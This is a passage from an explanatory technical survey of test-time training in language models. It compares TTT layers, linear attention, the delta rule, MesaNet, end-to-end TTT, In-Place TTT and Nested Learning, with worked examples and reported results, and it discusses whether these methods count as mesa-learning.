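Only the best solution matters in TTT-Discover, so its training objective favors a high best score over a high average. A model that always scores 5 has a higher average than one that scores 0 nine times out of ten and 9 once (5 against 0.9), so ordinary reinforcement learning would favor the first. Someone who needs a single good program should prefer the second, because its best attempt scores 9. TTT-Discover reports new records on almost every problem it attempted.

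In TTT-Discover, the updated model writes complete solutions. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes an alternative that updates a small model, which only proposes general changes, and leaves the writing to a much larger model. This avoids training the larger model on every problem. In the paper's example, the task is to write a program that packs irregular shapes made of squares.

### More computation with the same weights

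Test-time computation means any extra computing a system does before it answers. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, answer many times and pick the most common answer, or search through possible solutions, all without changing its weights. The Sokoban network from the previous section also improved its plans when given extra steps to compute, with no change to its weights.

Gozeten and colleagues count test-time training as one kind of test-time computation, and *TTRL* describes its method as a combination of the two. This is reasonable, since gradient steps are also computation, but not all test-time computation is training. For example, a program can have a model answer a question 64 times and report the most common answer without changing the model. This becomes test-time training if the program also uses the vote as a reward to update the model's weights.

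The distinction matters when papers attribute a gain to learning. A method that makes 64 attempts and updates the model should beat 64 attempts from the unchanged model, and preferably as many attempts as the unchanged model can make with the same total compute. In the ARC system, training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 graphics processor, which is enough time for a lot of extra sampling. A high ARC score doesn't prove that a system used test-time training, since o3 also scored highly and is known for its long chains of reasoning, not for updating its weights.

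### Answers to the four questions

The update changes weights, such as those in the early layers of the image classifier or in the ARC system's adapter. Any demonstrations in the final prompt also change the activations. Lu and colleagues' method is a borderline case because it uses gradient descent to change stored keys and values.

The designers wrote the update rule and chose the exercises. Outer training supplied the starting weights. In the ARC system, it also gave the model the ability to use demonstrations, and the update then improves that ability. Akyürek and colleagues distinguish their method from sequence layers whose memory is a set of weights. Sun and colleagues proposed a version of these layers in 2024 in which the exercise is also learned during outer training. In earlier work, people had designed the exercise by hand.

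The objective is easy to identify because it is written in the program's code. It may be the error in predicting the angle, the error on a left-out demonstration, agreement with a majority or a measured score. An explicit objective doesn't make the model a mesa-optimiser here, because a program outside the model searches for better weights. The gradient step isn't mesa-learning either, because outer training didn't produce it. However, whatever procedure the updated model uses to read its prompt may qualify as mesa-learning.

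The designers choose how long the change lasts. The picture classifier can restore its original weights after every picture or keep the updated ones for a whole stream, and the ARC system uses each adapter for one puzzle. TTT-Discover needs its trained model only until the search ends, since the result is the best solution found during the search.

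## Sequence layers whose memory is updated by a learning rule

The ARC system trains its model before the model answers. Some newer language models instead have layers that take gradient steps as the model processes the text. Researchers describe these layers as recurrent networks with an unusual memory, test-time training, or built-in mesa-optimisers, though the underlying formula is often the same.

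A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so each new token takes more work than the last. The layers in this section store the text in a memory of fixed size, usually a matrix, so the work per token stays constant. Thousands of tokens have to share that memory, so the rule for updating it matters a lot.

### The TTT layer

In 2024, Sun and colleagues proposed to make the memory a small model and to update it by training. For each token, the layer does the following:

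1. Three matrices turn the token's activations into a key k, a value v and a query q.
2. The memory W predicts the value from the key. In the simplest version, the prediction is Wk.
3. A gradient step on the squared error ‖Wk − v‖² changes W.
4. The layer applies the updated memory to the query and passes on the result, Wq.

The exercise needs no outside label, because the key and the value both come from the token. Outer training sets the three matrices, and therefore the exercise, by passing gradients back through the inner gradient steps. These gradients measure how a small change to a matrix, such as the key matrix, would have changed the memory and then the model's prediction of the next token. Outer training also sets the starting memory, which is the same for every text, and a formula for the size of each inner step.

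The inner training objective still isn't next-token prediction, and *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may therefore not suit language modelling well.

Sun and colleagues built two versions of the layer, TTT-Linear, whose memory is a matrix, and TTT-MLP, whose memory is a two-layer network. Updating the memory after every token is slow because each gradient depends on the previous update. The layers therefore process tokens in blocks of 16 and compute all 16 gradients from the memory as it was at the end of the previous block.

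The memory gets better at the task its learning rule trains it on. In the first three layers of a small network, each update lowered the memory's error on the current token, and this error also fell as the text went on. In the middle layers, the errors rose because the activations grew larger, but the updated memory's advantage over the starting memory kept growing there too.

### Linear attention, the delta rule and least squares

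The two regression pairs from earlier sections show how such layers differ. Suppose the first two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 2 and 3, and the third has the query (0, 1). We ignore the third token's own key and value. The memory is a row of two coefficients that starts at zero, and the step size s is 0.4. The coefficients (2, 1) fit both pairs, so the correct output for the query is 1.

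Linear attention adds every pair to the memory:

W ← W + s·v·kᵀ

As before, this gives the coefficients (2, 1.2) and the answer 1.2, the same as one gradient step on the squared error over both pairs. *MesaNet* derives the same rule from a different loss, −v·(Wk), which is low when the prediction is large and points in the same direction as the value. The gradient of this loss doesn't depend on what the memory already contains. The loss has no minimum, since larger values in W can always lower it further.

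The delta rule, which engineers have used since 1960, adds only what the memory got wrong:

W ← W + s·(v − Wk)·kᵀ

This rule takes a gradient step on each pair in turn, which earlier gave the coefficients (1.68, 0.88) and the answer 0.88. After the first step, the memory predicts 0.8 for the second key, so the second step uses only the remaining error of 2.2. DeltaNet, a recurrent network from 2021, uses this rule.

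A TTT layer can follow either rule, depending on its block size. If one block covers the whole text and the memory starts at zero, the layer computes every error against that empty memory, which makes it equivalent to linear attention. If each block is one token, the layer follows the delta rule, apart from some normalisation that Sun and colleagues added.

The mesa-layer of von Oswald and colleagues takes no gradual steps. At every token, it finds the memory that minimises

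½ Σ‖v − Wk‖² + ½ λ‖W‖²

where the sum covers all the pairs so far and the second term, the regularisation, discourages large coefficients. The layer doesn't have to store the pairs for this. It keeps two running sums, which in our example are

G = Σ v·kᵀ = (5, 3)

H = Σ k·kᵀ, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1)

G is what linear attention stores, apart from the step size, and H measures how much the keys overlap. To answer a query q, the layer solves (H + λI)q* = q, where I is the identity matrix, and then multiplies G by q*. Without regularisation (λ = 0), the query (0, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and the answer is 5 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 1. The answer is 0.8 with λ = 1 and 0.992 with λ = 0.1, approaching 1 as λ approaches 0.

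The three rules differ most when a text repeats itself. Suppose the layer receives only the pair (1, 0) → 2, several times in a row. The table shows what it then outputs for (1, 0).

| Rule | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| Delta rule | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| Least squares, λ = 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.95 |

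Linear attention overshoots 2 because it adds the same amount each time. The delta rule approaches 2 in smaller and smaller steps. Least squares almost reaches 2 after one reading, which is why *MesaNet* says it can store a new association in one shot.

### Titans and test-time regression

Titans, a design from Google researchers, falls between the delta rule and the larger TTT layers. According to *MesaNet*, it adds momentum to updates like those of Sun and colleagues. If half of each step carries over into the next, the delta rule in our example ends with the coefficients (2.08, 0.88) instead of (1.68, 0.88). The answer for (0, 1) stays the same, but the memory now gives 2.08 for the first key, which is closer to the true value of 2.

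*Test-time regression* (2025) puts all these layers into one framework. Each layer first memorises the keys and values by solving a regression problem, then retrieves an answer for the query. The layers differ in how they minimise the regression error. The framework also includes ordinary softmax attention. On our two pairs, softmax attention would give the first value a weight of 0.27 and the second 0.73, for an answer of 2.73. It can't reach the right answer of 1, because a weighted average of 2 and 3 always lies between them.

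Sun and colleagues also show that softmax attention is a learner of this averaging kind, and they broaden their definition of a TTT layer to include it. Under that definition, GPT-3 does test-time training whenever it reads a prompt, although it stores its examples in a list and takes no gradient steps. The framework is useful for comparing layers and inventing new ones, but we can't use it to distinguish systems that train at test time from those that don't, because it covers every transformer.

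### How well TTT layers predict text

Sun and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a popular recurrent network. They measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

On texts of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer did about equally well for the same amount of training computation. On texts of 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions did better than Mamba. On books of up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of the TTT models and the transformer kept improving. The transformer in this comparison used 2.8 times as much computation per prediction.

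Doing less arithmetic doesn't always save time. On Google's chips, a training step with 2,000-token texts took 0.27 seconds with TTT-Linear and 0.30 seconds with the transformer. But TTT-MLP moves a lot of data in and out of the processor's memory, which makes it much slower than you would expect from its number of operations. Sun and colleagues leave open whether layers with larger memories will be worth the extra time.

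They also started from linear attention and added their changes one after another, in models with 125 million weights.

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 15.23 |
| + learned starting memory | 15.27 |
| + normalisation and a skip connection in the memory | 14.05 |
| + blocks of 16 tokens instead of the whole text | 12.35 |
| + learned step size | 11.99 |
| + surrounding layers in the style of Mamba | 11.09 |

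The smaller blocks helped most. They let the memory correct for what earlier blocks had stored, which suggests that the layer benefits from correcting its errors. But 0.90 points of the total gain come from the layers around the memory, not from the learning rule.

### How well MesaNet predicts text

The original mesa-layer was impractical for language. It had to process tokens one by one, which made training about ten times slower in a model with 400 million weights. It also couldn't be combined with forget gates, which multiply the memory by a number between 0 and 1 at each token so that old content fades. Without these gates, the original layer's perplexity was about 23% higher than the new layer's.

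The new layer solves (H + λI)q* = q with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step. In our two-dimensional example, this takes two steps. With zero steps, q* equals q, and the layer computes linear attention with forget gates.

*MesaNet* compares models with up to 1 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens in texts of 2,048 tokens. The models share an architecture outside the memory layer, and each has a separately tuned learning rate, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The table shows results for the models with 1 billion weights. Recall is the percentage accuracy at finding information given in the context. The word puzzles are two of those from the GPT-3 experiments, with 100 examples in the prompt.

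| Model | Perplexity on government reports | Recall | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 9.99 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| DeltaNet | 10.02 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer that sees the last 1,024 tokens | 9.79 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Full transformer | 9.69 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

Among the layers with forget gates, better learning rules improve predictions only slightly. Replacing linear attention with exact least squares lowers perplexity by about 2%, whereas changing the block size alone lowered it by 12% in Sun and colleagues' much smaller models. Forget gates may explain some of this gap, since they also stop a memory from filling up with old pairs, and Sun and colleagues' linear attention had none.

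MesaNet does best on the word puzzles, though all the scores are low. On recall it is more than 10 points behind the full transformer, which can look up any earlier token. A transformer that sees only the last 1,024 tokens matches MesaNet's perplexity, so perplexity is a weak test of how well a memory stores distant text. The recurrent models predict better than the transformer near the start of a text and worse later. MesaNet keeps its lead over the transformer longer than most of them, past 512 tokens.

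A mesa-layer with 30 solver steps uses roughly 30 times as many arithmetic operations as linear attention. Stopping the solver once its answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about 9 steps with no loss in quality. The model also generated text at a competitive speed, because during generation the processor spends most of its time moving data rather than doing arithmetic.

### Is test-time training secretly linear attention?

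Most designers of TTT layers say that the memory stores pairs of keys and values and that the query retrieves them. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They tested LaCT in a language model with 760 million weights and in a model that generates new views of a scene. They also tested ViTTT, an image classifier. LaCT's memory is a small network, and its update includes momentum, normalisation of the memory's weights, and orthogonalisation, which evens out the strength of an update in different directions.

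They reversed the inner step so that it raised the inner loss, and retrained each model from scratch. In another test, they used the key in place of the query. They also removed the special features one after another until only plain linear attention was left. Picture quality is measured in decibels, and higher is better.

| Version | Perplexity (language) | Picture quality (new views) | Accuracy in % (classification) |
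|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Inner step reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key used as query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

These models did about as well as before when every step made the fit between keys and values worse, although a memory that works by fitting values to keys should suffer. Liu and colleagues also let trained models take extra inner steps on each input, which usually lowered the inner loss but made the predictions worse.

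They conclude that such layers don't memorise at test time. They prove that if the memory's last layer is linear and has no bias term, the output has the form of linear attention. The effective key is the input to the memory's last layer, and the effective value is the step size times the negative gradient of the inner loss with respect to the memory's output.

### What the reversed step shows

LaCT and ViTTT both use the loss −v·f(k), where f(k) is the memory's prediction. Raising this loss is the same as lowering it with the sign of every value v reversed. Outer training sets the matrix that produces the values, so a model trained from scratch can compensate by producing values with the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues give this explanation themselves. The experiment therefore mainly shows that outer training can compensate for a reversed sign in the loss.

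The same reversal would do more damage to the delta rule. In the example with the repeated pair, reversed linear attention gives −0.8, −1.6, −2.4 and −3.2, which are its normal answers with the signs flipped. The reversed delta rule gives −0.8, −1.92, −3.49 and −5.68. Each step increases the error, so the next step is larger, and changing the sign of the values doesn't stop this growth. Repeating the experiment on DeltaNet or TTT-Linear, which use the squared error, would therefore be a better test of whether these layers learn. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans but haven't tested this.

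The result for extra steps is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to running the models with a different number of steps than they were trained with. A real learner would have the same problem, since even gradient descent diverged in the regression experiments when von Oswald and colleagues repeated its step without scaling it down. In MesaNet, extra steps hardly change the answer once the solver has converged, but too few steps make predictions worse, especially late in the text.

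These layers don't need a separate query, since they can use the key instead. A layer can still retrieve information from its memory this way, because the memory returns a mixture of the values stored under similar keys.

### Linear attention can still be learning

The proof covers the squared error too, so we can apply it to the delta rule. The effective value of the second pair is then 0.4 × 2.2 instead of 0.4 × 3, and the formula for linear attention gives

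2 × 0.4 × (1, 0) + 2.2 × 0.4 × (1, 1) = (1.68, 0.88)

which is the delta rule's result. But to get the number 2.2, the layer has to predict the value from what it has stored and subtract. In ordinary linear attention, a token's value doesn't depend on the memory at all. The rewriting therefore moves the error correction into the definition of the value without removing it. As with the identity that turns a prompt into a weight change, the fact that a formula can take a certain form doesn't settle what the computation achieves.

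Plain linear attention doesn't rule out learning either, since with suitable keys and values it takes a gradient step on a regression problem. Sun and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that the simplest TTT layer is linear attention, and treated this as a reason to count linear attention as a learner. The two papers agree on the algebra here but disagree about what to call it.

Rewriting LaCT as linear attention isn't exact either. With momentum, LaCT orthogonalises a running sum of gradients, but the linear attention formula orthogonalises each pair separately and then adds the results. For a single number, orthogonalisation keeps only the sign, so orthogonalising 1 + 1 gives 1, while orthogonalising each 1 and adding gives 2. Orthogonalisation also matters to performance. Removing it from the language model raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80, more than any other removal.

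LaCT reached its lowest perplexity, 15.93, when it updated only the last layer of its memory on each text. Plain linear attention was 0.87 points worse than this version and 0.37 points worse than the original LaCT. Some of the simplified versions can process many tokens in parallel, which made the layer up to four times faster and sped up training of the whole model by 19%.

Liu and colleagues thus give good reasons to doubt that LaCT and ViTTT work by storing pairs accurately. The loss that both use has no best fit. This evidence doesn't cover layers that correct their errors. Sun and colleagues' gain from smaller blocks, which predates the criticism, suggests that the correction matters in those layers.

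### Rules from designers and rules from training

A TTT layer and the linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression can produce the same outputs, but only the TTT layer has the error and the gradient step written into its code. The code for linear attention just adds up products of keys and values, and outer training turned this into a gradient step on a useful error.

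If we replaced all the outer-trained weights with random numbers, the regression layer would no longer solve regression problems. The TTT layer would still take gradient steps to predict values from keys, but the keys and values would be random mixtures of the token's activations, so the memory would learn something useless.

This is also why researchers can't identify a mesa-optimiser by showing that a TTT layer or a mesa-layer reduces an error. The layer would do so even without outer training. *MesaNet* makes the same distinction. It relates its layer to mesa-optimisation because outer training discovers the objectives, but notes that outer training doesn't discover the optimisers.

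Outer training could still combine many such layers into a learning procedure that nobody wrote. MesaNet's lead on the word puzzles might come from its least-squares rule, from such a combination, or from both, and the scores don't show which.

### Answers to the four questions

The memory changes in response to the test input, while the projection matrices and all other outer-trained weights stay fixed. A TTT layer's memory also consists of weights, but they are temporary, like activations.

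The designers wrote the update rule. Outer training sets the projections, which determine what the memory learns to predict. In TTT layers, it also sets the starting memory and the step sizes.

These layers have an explicit objective. The delta rule takes steps that reduce a squared error, and the mesa-layer minimises one as accurately as its solver allows. LaCT and ViTTT also follow the gradient of an explicit loss, but a lower loss doesn't mean that they store the key-value pairs more accurately.

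The changes last until the text ends, and forget gates can make them fade sooner. The next text begins with the same starting memory.

These layers do test-time training because they take gradient steps on the test input or, in the mesa-layer, solve the same kind of problem directly. If we count their memory as activations, a model built from them can also do in-context learning in the usual sense, because its predictions improve as it reads more text while its trained weights stay the same. The layers are not mesa-learners, because outer training didn't produce their learning rule.

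## Language models that update some of their own weights while reading

The memory in a TTT layer is a small separate model that starts over with each text. Two newer methods instead update part of a transformer's ordinary feedforward networks, which hold much of what the model learned in outer training. This makes it harder to say whether the model is changing its weights or writing to a memory.

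### End-to-end test-time training

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use a transformer in which each token can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. This keeps the work per token constant, but the model loses direct access to anything earlier. To retain some of it, a program trains the model on the text as it reads:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
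2. The program computes the average loss of these predictions, as in ordinary language model training.
3. One gradient step changes the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the model's blocks. All other weights stay fixed.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights.

Each updated block also has a second feedforward network that never changes, to protect what the model learned earlier. The model also trains on the text it writes, updating after every 1,000 tokens.

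While reading, this method trains weights on the model's actual task, whereas a TTT layer trains its weights to predict values from keys. On 8,000-token texts, models with 760 million weights had a loss of 2.827 without updates, 2.818 with TTT layers and 2.805 with this method. Perplexity was therefore about 2% lower with this method than without updates.

Training a model on a text while it reads is an older idea called dynamic evaluation. Researchers usually trained the model beforehand as if its weights would stay fixed afterwards. Tandon and colleagues instead run the updates during outer training and minimise the resulting loss. As with TTT layers, this means passing gradients back through the inner steps.

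A model with a single weight w shows how updating while reading can change the best starting weight. Suppose its loss is w²/2 on one kind of text and 2(w − 1)² on another. If the weight stays fixed, the average loss is lowest at w = 0.8, because the same error in w adds more loss on the second kind. If the model instead takes one gradient step on the text it is reading, with a learning rate of 0.2, the step corrects 80% of the error in w on the second kind but only 20% on the first. The best starting weight is then 0.2. Its average loss is higher than that of 0.8 before the step, but after the step it is 0.032, compared with 0.104 when starting from 0.8.

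In a small experiment, a transformer with no attention was given ordinary training, and updating its weights while reading hardly helped. When the outer training included these updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

### Results on long texts

The main comparison used models with 3 billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At every length, the updated model predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, by about the same margin. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the texts got longer. Without updates, the transformer with the 8,000-token window was the worst model at 128,000 tokens, so the updates help.

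However, most of the advantage over full attention comes from the early part of the text. It appears even in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when the two models do the same calculation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because the updated model's starting weights only have to suit the next 1,000 tokens, while fixed weights have to suit every later position. Towards the end of a long text, the two models predict almost equally well, which is still a good result for the updated model because it can attend to only a small part of the text.

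The updates don't help with finding details. In one test, the model has to find a number hidden in unrelated text. The table gives accuracy in percent by text length.

| Model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| 8,000-token window, no updates | 100 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 43 | 27 | 16 | 5 |
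| End-to-end test-time training | 99 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |

The window covers 50% of a 16,000-token text, 25% of a 32,000-token text, 12.5% at 64,000 tokens and about 6% at 128,000. The scores are close to these shares, so the updated model apparently finds the number only when the number is still inside the window. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant.

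The model reads a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention. Training on texts of that length is also slightly faster, but training on 8,000-token texts takes 3.4 times as long, and most training uses short texts. Tandon and colleagues think training could start from a model already trained in the ordinary way, but they leave this for future work.

### In-Place TTT

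Feng and colleagues do start from trained models, and they keep full attention. In every sixth layer, their method updates the last matrix W of the feedforward network. After each chunk of text, the program applies

W ← W + η Σ v·zᵀ

where the sum covers the tokens in the chunk. Here z is the list of activations that W multiplies, and v is a target that depends on the tokens that follow. This is a gradient step on the loss −v·(Wz), the same kind of step as in linear attention. Since the change doesn't depend on W, a computer can work out the changes for all chunks at the same time and then add them up. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

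The target draws on later tokens so that the update helps predict the next token. In the story that mentions "Tarvin Road", the update at "Tarvin" stores the activations z together with the embedding of "Road", the list of numbers that represents that token. If "Tarvin" appears again in a later chunk and produces similar activations, W's output shifts towards "Road" and makes it more likely as the next token, much as an induction head would. If the target were the current token, the output would shift towards "Tarvin", which wouldn't help. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for a single block, assuming that different tokens have nearly unrelated embeddings.

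Outer training has to teach the model which targets to use. The parts that compute v start close to zero, so the updates initially change almost nothing. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens, in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The baseline received the same extra training without these updates. The table shows average accuracy in percent on RULER, a set of long-text tests.

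| Text length | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| 16,000 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| 32,000 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The advantage is largest at 64,000 tokens and half as large at the two longest lengths, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length. They report negligible extra time and memory, but the model keeps full attention, so its computation per token still grows with the length of the text. The gains were larger for a model of the same size that they trained from scratch on 8,000-token texts. Its score on 16,000-token texts rose from 6.6% to 20.0%.

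The updates themselves may not cause the gains in the table. In these tests, Feng and colleagues capped the size of each chunk's change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at 0.00001. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the changes over the longest text add up to at most 0.0026, before any scaling by the learning rate. Unless that rate is very large, this is tiny for a matrix with millions of entries. Part of the gain might come from the extra training, which adapted the rest of the model to the updates. Running the trained model with its updates switched off would be a simple check, but the paper doesn't report it.

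### Later work in 2026

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the activations that the same layer computes at the next token as the target of the in-place update, instead of building a target with a small additional network. Those activations already reflect the context. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the in-place updates selective, depending on the query.

Other researchers update models that were not specially prepared for it. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes its measurements as the baseline that end-to-end training and In-Place TTT improve on. It also says that both methods were reported to improve retrieval. In the number test above, however, end-to-end training did no better than the same window without updates.

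In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid special preparation because it can raise scores by itself. They trained Qwen3.5-27B briefly on sentences such as "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483" and then removed the sentence from the input. The model was right 1.5% of the time when asked for the code, and never when asked what it had just been told. Models did far better with the text in the prompt.

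The researchers then gave each text a random identifier and trained the model to produce the text when given that identifier. At test time, the prompt listed the identifiers and told the model to treat the corresponding texts as earlier conversation. Accuracy rose to 75.6% on the first question and 98.0% on the second. A model can evidently store a text in its weights, but it may need a cue in the prompt to use that text as context.

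### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the distinction between learning in weights and learning in context. It defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, regardless of what changes inside the model. It calls test-time training "parametric in-context learning" because the model compresses the context into parameters and loses what it learned when the context is gone. Attention counts as non-parametric in-context learning, since it keeps the whole context. The paper also classes pretraining as in-context learning, with the entire training set as the context.

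These names reflect the idea of sorting a model's components by how often they update. The feedforward weights of an ordinary transformer don't change during use, so their update frequency is zero. Behrouz and colleagues assign attention an infinite frequency because it recomputes its output from the context for every token. TTT layers and feedforward networks that are updated during use lie between these extremes.

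Outer training can set the starting memory of a linear attention layer. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, as does a feedforward network reduced to a single matrix. The only difference is that the network uses the same matrix for every text, while the attention layer adds v·kᵀ, the outer product of the token's value and key vectors, to its matrix at every token.

They also propose a model with a chain of feedforward networks that update at different intervals. If three networks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, then over a 50,000-token story the first updates 50 times, the second 5 times and the third not at all. If the first network overwrites information, one of the slower ones may still hold it. In one version, the fast networks return to a starting point when their context ends, and the next slower network learns that starting point.

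### Benefits and costs of the wider definition

The proposal describes attention, memory layers and weight updates in the same terms, so researchers can compare them by what they store, which objective they follow and how often they change. Researchers also don't need to decide whether a TTT layer's memory counts as weights or activations.

Widening "in-context learning" to include weight changes causes problems for the many claims that assume it excludes them. Brown and colleagues found it remarkable that GPT-3 improved with examples and without gradient steps. If training by gradient descent is itself in-context learning, the term no longer describes what they found remarkable. Similarly, Dai and colleagues asked whether in-context learning works like gradient descent. Under the wider definition, some in-context learning is gradient descent by definition, so we learn nothing from that answer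 about how a language model processes a prompt.

Behrouz and colleagues say in-context learning is a direct consequence of having several levels of updates, not an emergent ability. Their disagreement with earlier work on GPT-3 is mostly about the definition of in-context learning. The GPT-3 work was about how well large models follow a prompt, and Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that good performance also needs a well-trained slow level.

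The registry code experiment shows that the problem goes beyond terminology, because the same sentence had very different effects in the prompt and in the weights. A result about prompts therefore needs a new test before anyone applies it to models that update their weights, even if both kinds of learning now have the same name.

In-context learning in the wider sense also cannot be defined by the loss of what was learned, because a model keeps what it learned in pretraining long after the training data are gone. Similarly, in end-to-end test-time training, a passage's effect on the weights remains after the passage has left the attention window, and disappears only because the program restores the starting weights.

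### One matrix, three names

Suppose one row of the matrix that In-Place TTT updates has only two entries, (1, 0). In the first chunk, a token has activations z = (0, 1) and a target of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds 0.1 × 2 × (0, 1) to the row, which becomes (1, 0.2). For a later input of (1, 1), the row's output is 1.2 instead of 1. When the text ends, the program restores the row to (1, 0).

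We can describe these events in three ways:

| Event | As a weight | As a fast weight | As a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row starts at (1, 0) | Pretraining has set the weight | Slow training has set the starting value | The recurrent network has a learned initial state |
| It becomes (1, 0.2) | A gradient step trains the weight | The slow weights determine what to write | The network moves to its next state |
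| It returns to (1, 0) | The program restores the model | The program clears the memory | A new sequence begins |

Papers describe the updated weights as fast weights, as memory or as a hidden state. Feng and colleagues treat the matrix their model updates as an ordinary weight that also serves as a fast weight, which changes with each input while the slow weights stay fixed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) calls such fast weights "test-time memory". Tandon and colleagues note that their whole model can be seen as a recurrent network whose hidden state is the updated feedforward networks.

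Whether we call the row a weight, a fast weight or a hidden state, it has two entries and keeps its change until the text ends. The output is still 1.2, the designers still wrote the rule that produced it, and outer training still determined how the model computes the target. The name changes only the answer to "Did the weights change?", which is yes for a weight, partly for a fast weight and no for a hidden state. On the usual definition, that answer decides whether the model is doing in-context learning, so it is better to state the facts than to rely on the label.

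In Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights, the updates change 88 million weights. A provider that serves many users would have to keep a separate copy of these 88 million for every text the model is reading. At two bytes per weight, each copy takes 176 megabytes.

Whatever terms are used for them, these models also differ in whether outer training included the updates. The registry code model and the end-to-end model both take gradient steps on the next-token loss, but only the end-to-end model had outer training that prepared it for those steps.

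### Keeping the update after the text ends

If the program doesn't restore the row, and the next text has the same activations with a target of −2, the update adds (0, −0.2) to the row and returns it from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0). The two updates cancel, so the row keeps nothing from either text. If the program had restored the row between the texts, the row would now be (1, −0.2).

If a model keeps its weight updates from one text to the next, the order of the texts matters, and learning from new texts can overwrite what the model learned from old ones. These are the central problems of continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning as their data change. According to Tandon and colleagues, researchers in that field conventionally test a model on both past and present data, and most of their algorithms are designed to prevent forgetting.

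If the weight updates persist, a person who starts with an empty prompt could also get an answer that depends on somebody else's document. Feng and colleagues reset the weights between documents to prevent this leakage. Outer training prepared the starting weights for reading only one text, so good results on a 128,000-token book don't show that the model would still work after its weights had been updated on thousands of texts.

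Both papers present their methods in terms of continual learning, although they reset the weights between texts. Tandon and colleagues treat reading a single long text as a continual learning problem, which is reasonable because later chapters can differ from earlier ones. But their tests don't measure whether a model remembers one book while learning from the next.

Keeping the changes can still help when successive inputs are alike, as it did for the picture classifier. Tandon and colleagues cite similar results for a robot that learned from a video stream. Documents from different users, however, may have much less in common.

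### Answers to the four questions

In both methods, reading the text changes some feedforward weights as well as the activations that attention stores. The designers wrote the update rule, and outer training prepared the model for it. End-to-end test-time training lowers the next-token loss on the text, while In-Place TTT uses a loss that has no minimum, like that of linear attention. The changed weights last until the program resets them at the end of the text.

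Both methods are test-time training. As in the ARC system, the gradient step is not mesa-learning, but whatever the attention layers do with examples they can attend to may be.
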